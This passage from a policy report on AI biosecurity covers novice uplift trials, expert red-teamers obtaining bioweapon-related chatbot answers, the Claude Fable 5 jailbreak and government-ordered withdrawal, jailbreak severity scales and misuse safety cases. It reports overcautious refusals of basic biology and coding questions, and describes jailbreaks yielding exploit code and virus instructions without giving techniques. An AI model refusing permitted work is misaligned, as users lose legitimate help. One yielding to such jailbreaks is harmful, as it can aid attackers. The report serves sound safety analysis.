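| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 had a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

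A novice can ask a poor question or ignore a good answer, so these counts don't measure how often the models were wrong. But Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models frequently gave wrong advice, and did worse when people wrote poor prompts. Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

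Developers keep making models more accurate, though they can't do much about a novice's lack of practice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held the participants back, so they think a new trial could find more uplift. This remains a prediction, because they tested the models' advice but not how well people did with it.

### Novices at a computer

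*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that needed no laboratory. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, and from SecureBio. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer task each, with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

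Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with AI. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but these figures appear to be odds ratios. The ratio of the two percentages is about 3.5, which is fairer to compare with Active Site's 1.42.

| Test | Internet only | With AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
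| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| A coding task from the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 16.7% | 77.8% | Not given |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | Not given |

Long-Form Virology was the one test in which AI gave no advantage. The researchers had given every participant the scientific paper that contained the key information, so perhaps much of AI's benefit in the other tests came from helping participants find the right information. But the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes this result less reliable than the others.

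Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. This does not make them better virologists, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the AI models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices using AI scored 25.3%. The study largely measured how well novices passed on answers that the models could already produce.

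It also relied on only ten participants for all the results on the written and multiple-choice tests. They were novices in biology, but some had experience in testing AI models or writing prompts.

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This does not fully support their conclusion that safeguards hardly hinder misuse, because the participants were answering test questions, some of which a well-designed safeguard might allow, and the figure comes from what they happened to write about the experience.

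### Why the two studies disagree

The models came from the same period, so the main difference is the type of task. A novice taking a written test can submit the model's answer and lose one mark if it is wrong. In a laboratory, the novice still has to carry out the instructions, and one wrong choice can ruin weeks of work. The people who used the wrong pieces of DNA could not correct that mistake by being careful afterwards.

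The control groups also started from very different levels. A novice score of 5% without AI can rise several-fold. But 55.3% of Active Site's internet group succeeded at the cell task, so even perfect help could not have doubled that rate.

Getting good advice from a model also takes skill. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a picture may be a novice's easiest way to describe a problem. People who used AI more did no better at the cell task. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

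Anthropic had already seen a similar split in its own trials. Claude greatly improved novices' written plans for acquiring a biological weapon, but a 2024 laboratory trial with only eight participants and basic tasks found no uplift. Even participants without Claude did surprisingly well, which left little room for it to help. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people think. The evidence from Active Site's harder tasks was mixed, since more novices than expected could keep cells alive, but very few could complete all the tasks.

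### What expert red-teamers say

Specialists who have themselves questioned the models are often more worried than the Active Site result suggests. In April 2026, The New York Times reported on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that such specialists had shared with it (reprinted in The Star as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, 2026).

David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, tested an unreleased model for a company that he cannot name because of a confidentiality agreement. He said the model described how to plan an attack and answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask". The company added some safeguards afterwards, but he thought they were not enough. Another scientist asked Google's Deep Research tool how to make a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and received 8,000 words of instructions. He found errors in them but thought they could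 still significantly help someone with bad intentions.

The companies replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let anyone cause harm. Google said its biologists had reviewed conversations between an earlier Gemini model and Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and judged the information public and harmless. It also said its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests, including the one for the pandemic virus.

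Both February studies test the "already public" argument, because their control groups could use the internet. The laboratory result gives it some support, at least for novices using mid-2025 models, since AI did little to help participants finish the work. The computer-based result is evidence against it, since the control group scored only about 5% even though they could search public sources. Public information can still be hard to find, check and put together, and a search engine is not much use to people who don't know what to search for.

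The experts' evidence is also limited because they chose which conversations to share and had no comparison group. The newspaper withheld the most dangerous details, so outsiders cannot check how useful the answers were. An answer that impresses an expert who could carry it out may still be useless to a novice.

The newspaper also showed the conversations to seven other specialists, and some of the apparent disagreement arises because they have different users in mind. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared a virus to a Swiss watch and doubted that an amateur could take one apart and put it back together, but he was more concerned about experienced people using AI. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who was also on the Active Site trial's advisory board, thought some of the conversations could help skilled biologists refine a plan of attack.

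Neither worry conflicts with the Active Site result, because the trial excluded anyone with real training. A trained biologist would be more likely to notice the wrong answers that wasted weeks of novices' time, and would need less help with the practical work.

The same article describes a suspect who was not a complete novice, a physician arrested in the Indian state of Gujarat the previous August. Police accused him of trying to extract a lethal toxin for an attack, and an investigator told the newspaper that he had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI said that, judging by public reports, the information was already available online. The case shows that people suspected of planning attacks consult chatbots, but not that the answers made a difference.

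### Trials that finish after the models have changed

Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, partly because such trials take a long time. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that the Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year, and that finding people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than cost. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was still under way, and the results came out in February 2026, almost six months after the trial ended.

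Tests of newer models working alone have had mixed results. The latest models scored between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to Hindustan Times, about twice the score of the novices with AI in Zhang and colleagues' study. But in *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) asked five models to decide what to do next at 20 points in real laboratory projects, and the best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met only about 40% of the criteria. The models' responses to one-sentence hints suggested that they had relevant knowledge they weren't using, but a novice wouldn't know which hint to give. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces another test, with 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw laboratory data. It too tests AI agents alone, so it doesn't measure what a person would achieve with their help.

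The Active Site trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make the typical novice competent at building viruses within eight weeks. It would be a poor reason to remove safeguards from a model released in late 2026. It is also unclear whether the work was easier or harder in the trial than it would be for a real attacker. The organisers made it easier by providing a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and by never asking anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, work with other people and practise at home.

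The result also leaves the argument between precaution and marginal risk unsettled. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which is too wide for a developer that must rule out serious uplift and for one that waits for proof of any uplift. A larger trial would narrow the interval, but a developer that releases a new model every few months can't wait a year for each result.

A quicker check would be to ask each new model the Active Site participants' recorded questions before its release and have specialists mark the answers. This would show whether the model still gives the bad advice that stopped many participants in 2025, though it could not show that a novice would succeed.

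## Claude Fable 5: a model withdrawn by government order after a jailbreak

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 offline three days after its release, because researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of its safeguards. The jailbreak concerned software flaws, not biology. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this as the first time a government's intervention led to general access to a model being suspended. A biological finding could one day lead to a similar order, so it matters how officials reached this one and why they reversed it.

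### Three weeks in June

The order also covered Mythos 5, the version of the same model with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of organisations to defend software against attack.

- On 9 June, Anthropic released both.
- On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both under export controls. His letter arrived on a Friday at 5:21 p.m., and within hours Anthropic had suspended the models worldwide.
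- On 26 June, the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again.
- On 30 June, the Commerce Department withdrew the controls.
- On 1 July, Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users around the world.

Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before it gave any foreign person access to the models. As the law firm Steptoe explains, American law treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export to that person's home country, even if the person is in the United States. The order therefore covered customers abroad, foreign customers in America and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick did not order a worldwide shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut everyone out.

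### What Amazon found

Amazon's researchers used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use to break into a system. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks, and that every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed none of the abilities that make Mythos 5 unusually dangerous.

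Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, working with the government. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't show how well it blocks other ways of getting the same help. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive when it first came out, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

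In its announcement, Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did rate the old safeguards that highly, the department's testers and the officials behind the order disagreed sharply about the same product.

### The government's reasons

In his letter, Lutnick gave a broader reason than the jailbreak. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld and Shepardson, Reuters) reported that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. But an administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and Anthropic would not pause the release.

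The government's description of the finding is much more alarming than Anthropic's. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that administration officials said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround in Fable 5 that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced version. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said the workaround enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

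The two sides also disagree about what happened on 12 June. The official who spoke of "recklessness" said Anthropic did not take the request to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that the government gave no details when it asked the company to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

Outsiders can't check either description of the jailbreak. The government did not publish the order or its reasons, as Just Security noted, and Amazon said it does not share the details of such discussions. The outcome fits Anthropic's description somewhat better, because a classifier aimed at one technique would have been a weak reason to let the model return if the jailbreak had unlocked everything Mythos 5 could do. But Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings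 about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred only to an evaluation of the risks the models "now presented", and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

### Whether the order was lawful and wise

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Export controls most naturally cover a model's parameters, because these are technology that someone could copy and send abroad. But ordinary customers never receive Fable 5's parameters, which stay on Anthropic's servers. So a control on parameters alone would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the people needed to repair the safeguards.

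The government could instead argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology, for example if they help someone carry out a cyberattack. Rozenshtein thinks this is arguable, but he also thinks a ban on all foreign access would then depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. It is also doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

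Secrecy made the Fable 5 dispute hard to judge, and the same difficulty would arise with a biological jailbreak. An official who wanted to restrict a model's answers about a dangerous virus would have to show that the safeguards had failed to block them, but might be unable to publish the evidence without spreading dangerous information. Because secrecy would often be necessary in such a case, someone independent would need access to the finding to check it.

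Commerce Department export-control chief Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the June order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If so, the government reversed its approval within days, based on a finding that Anthropic says it had not seen in writing.

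More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that it had taken the best tools away from defenders. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the blanket restriction "highly questionable". But Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, agreed with the Republican administration that the models' reach into federal and financial systems was very concerning.

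Politics makes the precedent harder to interpret. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. The order may not have been a reprisal, but the government will find that hard to show because it acted on one company's jailbreak without a published standard. Fox Business' sources offer another explanation. They say officials had told Anthropic that its release would be the first test of an executive order on AI signed on 2 June.

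Anthropic later proposed a much narrower power in a draft bill. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which draws on a Politico report, the government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), stresses that this is an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

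### The safety margin

Anthropic calls Amazon's finding minor because of how it sets its classifiers. It deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It calls these extra blocked requests a safety margin.

Suppose a classifier rates every request for danger from 0 to 100, and harmful requests score above 70. If the developer blocks only requests above 70, a request rated 80 will get through if a disguise lowers its score by 20 points. If the developer blocks everything above 40, the disguised request still fails because it scores 60. The band from 40 to 70 is the safety margin, but people with harmless requests in that band don't get answers.

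Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak:

- A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request inside the margin. In the example, the disguise might move a probably harmless request from 50 to 30.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them.

Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June to be minor. That is easier to accept where the model found vulnerabilities than where it wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic's later list of what its classifiers should block treats writing exploits as a clearly high-risk use. Its case for calling the jailbreak minor therefore depends heavily on weaker models having written the same code.

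Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the Fable 5 case in arguing that narrow jailbreaks in high-risk fields are still dangerous.

Anthropic made Fable 5's margin for cybersecurity much larger than in any earlier launch. Biologists face the same trade-off. Days after the model returned, some users reported that it was refusing basic biology questions, although the jailbreak did not involve biology. Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards in August.

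### A score for jailbreaks

In Anthropic's view, the June dispute was so confused partly because governments and developers had no common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began work on one, and in July it published a draft called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. The scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. It combines four scores:

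- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

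If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated 0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the four scores set a minimum level. Assessors may raise this level but not lower it. They may raise it, for example, because a single answer is severe enough on its own or because the developer can't fix the problem soon.

The comparison with existing tools changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

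Amazon's finding would probably also score zero, if weaker models could do everything it described. Anthropic drafted the scale just after losing access to its best product over that finding, so it had an interest in a rule that would have cleared the product. The rule is still reasonable for software, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is a poor reason to take a tool away from defenders.

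In November, the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* finds the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, but could not confirm that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, had helped to write it. The Forum grades almost the same four things as Anthropic from 0 to 3 and combines the grades into a rating from low to critical. It gives the most weight to capability gain, and says developers should still handle a jailbreak rated zero through their ordinary procedures.

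The framework covers only cybersecurity and is not ready for use. The Forum plans to test it on different jailbreaks and has asked for comments by 21 December, according to Kumari in *Explained*. The Forum advises against relying on the scores in the meantime.

### Two invented biological findings

Suppose testers report two jailbreaks of a new model's biological safeguards. In the first, a specialist with privileged access spends weeks finding a wording that gets the model to solve one difficult problem in work with one dangerous virus. The answer is correct and isn't available from any other public model or source, but the wording works only for that problem.

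The second is a paragraph that anyone can paste in front of a question. It works on most of the forbidden biology questions, and someone has posted it on a public forum. The answers are vaguer than an unprotected model's, so they would save a novice some searching but contain nothing new to an expert.

The Forum's 0-to-3 scores might look like this, although another assessor could reasonably differ by a point here and there:

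| | Narrow finding | Universal finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 1 |
| Capability scope | 0 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 1 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 |
| Simple total | 4 | 10 |

The extra weight on capability gain should narrow the difference, but the universal finding would probably still rank higher. That ranking makes sense for deciding what to repair first, because anyone can already use the public paragraph, while only the specialist and the developer know the narrow technique.

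It is much less sensible as a measure of how much harm each could do. An organised group stuck on exactly that problem could gain more from the narrow answer than from a hundred vague ones. Anthropic's draft allows for this by letting assessors raise the level for one sufficiently dangerous answer. But the most important biological cases then depend on the assessors' discretion, and a common scale helps least with those.

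### Where a scale built for software fits badly

When someone finds a software vulnerability, the program's owner can patch it, and the attacker's knowledge then loses much of its value. Anthropic can therefore argue that finding software flaws usually helps defenders more than attackers. A developer can also block a biological jailbreak, but users will still know what the model has already told them, and nobody can patch a virus. Vaccines and treatments are the nearest equivalent to a patch, but they take far longer to produce and distribute than a software update.

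Comparing a model's answers with today's tools has a related problem, because the baseline keeps changing. Log4Shell became less dangerous as people learned to detect and repair it, but a biological answer might drop to zero on the scale merely because an open-weight model could give it too, even though it was as dangerous as before. The fixed baselines in OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology thresholds avoid this. A biological severity scale could report both comparisons. The gain over today's tools would show whether blocking this jailbreak would achieve much, and the gain over the tools of a fixed year would show how much help attackers can now get in total.

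Anthropic's draft also gives too little weight to helping novices. Its highest score for capability gain goes to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts, but Anthropic's first biological threshold concerns people with only basic technical training. A jailbreak that gave thousands of such people competent advice might get only a middling score, even though it is exactly the kind of risk that threshold is meant to cover.

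Biological attacks are also slow, because the attacker still needs weeks or months in a laboratory after the jailbreak. Measuring the effort between a jailbreak and a working attack makes sense for cyberattacks, where the model may be able to do most of the work itself. The public paragraph above gets the top score for ease because a novice can paste it, but few novices in the Active Site trial finished the core tasks, even with AI. A biological scale would need a separate score for the practical work that remains.

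An attacker who gets the crucial answer from a model today might still be months from having a biological weapon, but that delay helps defenders only if they act during it. Anthropic's example of the most severe kind of jailbreak is one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. Waiting for the equivalent in biology would mean waiting for an outbreak. The "imminent" danger in Anthropic's draft bill raises the same difficulty, because an attack that is months away might not count as imminent. A developer that learns of a serious biological jailbreak should therefore block the technique and immediately search its records for anyone who has already used it. If the attacker still needs many more answers, closing the account may prevent the attack.

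Capability gain matters most on both scales and is also the hardest to measure in biology. Anthropic could run Amazon's tasks on weaker models and see whether the code worked, and the review took about two weeks. Nobody can safely test a biological answer that way, and even with harmless stand-ins, the Active Site trial took eight weeks. Specialists would have to estimate the gain within days, and a government deciding whether to withdraw a model would have to rely mostly on that estimate.

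## Safety cases: a proposed rule for turning test results into a release decision

When Amazon reported its jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic and the government had no agreed rule for how serious a finding had to be to justify taking the model down. In a safety case, the developer does most of that reasoning in advance. It argues from evidence that the risk of misuse stays below a stated limit, and commits to specific actions if later evidence undermines the argument.

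*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't give much help, so safeguards hardly matter. Anthropic could not make that argument for Claude Opus 4. A developer in that position needs the second kind, a control case, which depends on the safeguards.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues wrote out a control case for an imaginary developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). Three of the six researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and the example follows the institute's guidance on evaluating safeguards.

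### Stating the harm and the limit

A developer who learns that experts need seven hours to break a model's safeguards still doesn't know whether to release it. The AI Security Institute wants developers to choose a measure of how well safeguards work, and then set a threshold on that measure for each level of risk.

In its earlier guidance, the AI Security Institute suggests turning usage rules into requirements, so that "users may not do this" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from being able to do this". After testing, the developer writes down why its evidence and its plan for later tests are good enough. The institute wants outsiders to criticise this justification and sees value in publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

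Clymer and colleagues add a harm threshold, *T*, which could be a number of deaths or an amount of damage per year. In their safety case, the developer claims that the model, with its safeguards on, does not raise expected harm above *T*. The aim is to make a dangerous model about as safe as a less capable one without safeguards. In OpenAI's terms, a model rated High should pose no more risk in use than an unprotected model rated below High.

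Three narrower claims support the main one:

- The model can add serious risk only by helping novices along one identified route.
- Risk along that route stays below *T* as long as the developer keeps its safeguards and follows its stated policies.
- The developer will in fact keep the safeguards in place.

A critic can then say exactly which claim is wrong. The first claim is narrow, because "novice" here means someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Trained biologists and well-funded groups would need a separate case.

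### Measuring the effort to defeat the safeguards

Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that covers the chosen route. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many answers each person obtains and the hours spent. Each answer is scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the unprotected model's answer. A jailbreak that produces vague answers therefore gets a partial score, whereas a test for universal jailbreaks alone might not record it.

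Clymer and colleagues want the testers to be better than real attackers at getting past the model's safeguards. They propose hiring skilled contractors, paying them a bonus for the risk they expose, and excluding anyone who owns shares in the developer. Testers may use other AI models and look for jailbreaks on black markets. They may start with the easiest requests, although a real attacker would need particular answers in a particular order.

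Account bans are harder to test. If the developer keeps closing testers' accounts, the testers spend their time opening new ones and find fewer jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues would leave the accounts open, tell testers when they would have been banned, and add the time needed to get a new account to their total hours. A second team would measure that time by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and specialists would estimate the effect of methods that testers can't legally try.

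Repairs to the safeguards cause a similar difficulty. A tester with a universal jailbreak could get every request answered in an afternoon, but a real attacker can use only a few answers a day and may lose the jailbreak at the next repair. The hypothetical developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours. During the test, it also updates them whenever a tester gets three answers, the most its specialists think a novice could use in a day.

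### Converting hours into expected harm

The developer now has to work out whether the extra hours would stop anyone. Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model, which treats safeguards as a delay. Let *U*(*t*) be an attacker's chance of success after *t* days with an unprotected model, and *S*(*t*) the chance with safeguards on. If the attacker makes *r* requests at a rate of *Q* a day, and getting them past the safeguards takes *E* extra days, then

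*S*(*r*/*Q* + *E*) = *U*(*r*/*Q*)

Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and can use three a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If defeating the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker doesn't reach the same chance of success until day 60, and someone who would have given up after a month never reaches it.

Expected harm per year is then

*a* × *D* × ∫ *S*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the average damage from a success, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The developer does the same calculation for a world without the model and subtracts that result. The difference is the harm the model adds, which it compares with *T*.

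Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the assumptions are false, including that the number of attempts stays fixed and that the model affects success only by changing how long an attempt takes. They think developers can choose figures so that each of these errors overstates the risk.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A simpler version of the calculation is enough to show how the parts fit together. **Every figure in this example is invented.** Suppose that 100 people a year attempt a biological attack and would turn to the model for help. The safeguards stop 95 of them from getting any, and 5 get past. Help from the model raises a person's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, a gain of 0.2 percentage points. The model therefore adds

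5 × 0.002 = 0.01 successes a year

or one every hundred years on average. The same 100 people would achieve 0.1 successes a year without the model, so it raises the total by a tenth. If an average success killed 1,000 people, the added harm would be 10 expected deaths a year, although in nearly every year the actual number would be zero.

Now suppose that someone posts a universal jailbreak and all 100 people can use it. The yearly rate becomes

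100 × 0.002 = 0.2

which is 20 times as high. If the developer repairs the weakness after two weeks, the total for the year is

(50/52 × 0.01) + (2/52 × 0.2) ≈ 0.017

Those two weeks add almost as much risk as the other fifty.

The next table shows the added successes in a year with one public jailbreak, depending on how strong the safeguards were at launch and how long the repair took.

| Attempts getting past the safeguards at launch | No public jailbreak | Repaired after 14 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
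|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100 | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.064 |
| 5 in 100 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0.057 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.051 |

### Why the speed of repair matters

A developer in the middle row with a 14-day repair time could lower the year's total from 0.017 to about 0.010 by strengthening its safeguards until only 1 attempt in 100 gets past. Keeping the same safeguards but repairing the jailbreak in one day would lower the total almost as much, to about 0.011. If repairs take three months, the strength of the safeguards at launch makes very little difference.

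The table does leave out one advantage of strong safeguards, which is that public jailbreaks should appear less often.

The sum could also overstate the harm from two weeks of exposure, since an attack takes a long time and the attacker may lose the model's help partway through. Clymer and colleagues account for this by simulating many attempts that begin at different times. In their example, risk passes the limit only three months after a universal jailbreak appears, so they consider a one-month deadline for repairs short enough. They call the one-month deadline arbitrary, and the three-month result depends on figures they chose for illustration.

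But the attacker keeps whatever answers the model has already given. A public jailbreak may also attract people who would not otherwise have tried, which the simulation assumes doesn't happen. If news of the jailbreak doubled the number of attempts for those two weeks, the total in the invented example would be about 0.029. Each newcomer adds the full 0.3% because they would otherwise have had no chance of success.

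Response time includes the time before anyone notices the problem. Anthropic said in 2025 that it could often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but that fixing a fundamental weakness could take weeks or months. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio received updated configurations a week after giving OpenAI its first findings. These times are all measured from when the developer learns of the weakness.

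An incident at Anthropic shows how misleading repair time can be when it is reported alone. According to The Next Web, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the access had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Claude Mythos Preview with no classifiers blocking biological content.

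### Deciding in advance what triggers action

The imaginary developer releases the model only if estimated risk is below *T*. It keeps testing after release, and if it forecasts that risk will exceed *T*, it corrects the deployment within a month, usually by repairing the safeguards but in an extreme case by restricting access to the model.

Continued testing is necessary because far more people attack a model after release than before. Clymer and colleagues prefer a permanent red team or bug bounty to occasional tests, which would leave the developer guessing what happened between them. They also propose that the developer buy jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls to what a novice might pay.

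A limit is more useful when the developer converts it into days. In the invented example, if *T* is 0.02 added successes a year, the developer starts at 0.01 and can have about 19 days of full exposure a year before it reaches the limit. It might therefore promise to start work on a repair the day it confirms a public jailbreak, to stop answering advanced biology questions from unvetted users if it has no working repair within a week, and to take the model offline if it still has none after two weeks. That leaves five days for jailbreaks that it is slow to notice.

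The second step would shut out many legitimate biologists, and managers will be tempted to wait another day for the repair. That temptation is a good reason to set the deadlines before anyone knows which product they will affect. Clymer and colleagues also suggest practising the response before release, much as organisations hold fire drills.

The developer also has to define the trigger precisely, because people will disagree about what counts as "a serious jailbreak." A better trigger would be "a public technique that gets useful answers to half of our test requests," which can be checked in an afternoon. A severity score like the Frontier Model Forum's might eventually provide the definition, once there is a version for biology.

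### Numbers that nobody knows

The number of attackers may be the least reliable figure in the calculation. In September 2026, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days of use, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. That rate would mean more than 400 a year. But Anthropic could not tell whether any of these users intended harm, and the people in its published case studies were working scientists, not novices. The true number of attempts could be hundreds a year or almost none.

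Uplift is also uncertain, because nobody has measured a model's effect on a whole attack. The invented example assumes that the model triples an attacker's chance of success, which is slightly above the range the Active Site trial found for single laboratory tasks.

The usual reply is to work with ranges. Suppose there are between 20 and 500 attempts a year, and the model's help adds between 0.05 and 1 percentage point to the chance of success. If 5% of attempts still get past the safeguards, the model adds between 0.0005 and 0.25 successes a year. A limit of 0.02 falls well inside that range, so the developer can't use the estimate to decide whether to release the model.

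It could use the upper figure to be safe, but Clymer and colleagues warn that excessive caution can amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies for no reason. They describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but they think an uncertain model is generally better than none.

If 5% of attempts normally get past the safeguards, a jailbreak that lets every attempt through multiplies the added risk by 20, whether there are 20 attempts a year or 500. The calculation is therefore much more useful for comparing two safeguards, or two repair times, than for proving that a model is safe enough. A developer could reasonably use it to set repair deadlines while admitting that it can't establish the absolute risk.

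The method also works badly for attacks that need only a few answers or a few days, because a one-month deadline doesn't protect against an attacker who gets everything in one session. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem.

### A developer arguing its own case

A safety case still leaves the developer judging itself, and Anthropic's contractor platforms show what an internal argument can miss. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through these platforms. The same setting turned off both blocking and logging. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

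This contradicts the third supporting claim, that the developer will keep its safeguards in place. Clymer and colleagues support it partly by saying that nobody outside the developer is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. In this case the developer had removed them itself, apparently without realising what that meant for its risk assessment.

Anthropic searched the old conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. But it said that discovering this gap made it more likely that there were others it didn't know about, and in February 2026 it raised its assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low".

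Outside review can help catch errors in such arguments. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI systems automating research. METR criticised the small sample and the framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. The review did not cover biology, but reviewers could examine a biological case the same way if they could see the confidential parts. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports. The Next Web noted in August that the trust had not done so.

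Triggers set in advance make it harder for the developer to reinterpret bad news after it arrives, though they don't make the original estimate more accurate. They work best if an outsider can see both the trigger and the evidence.

### What developers have published

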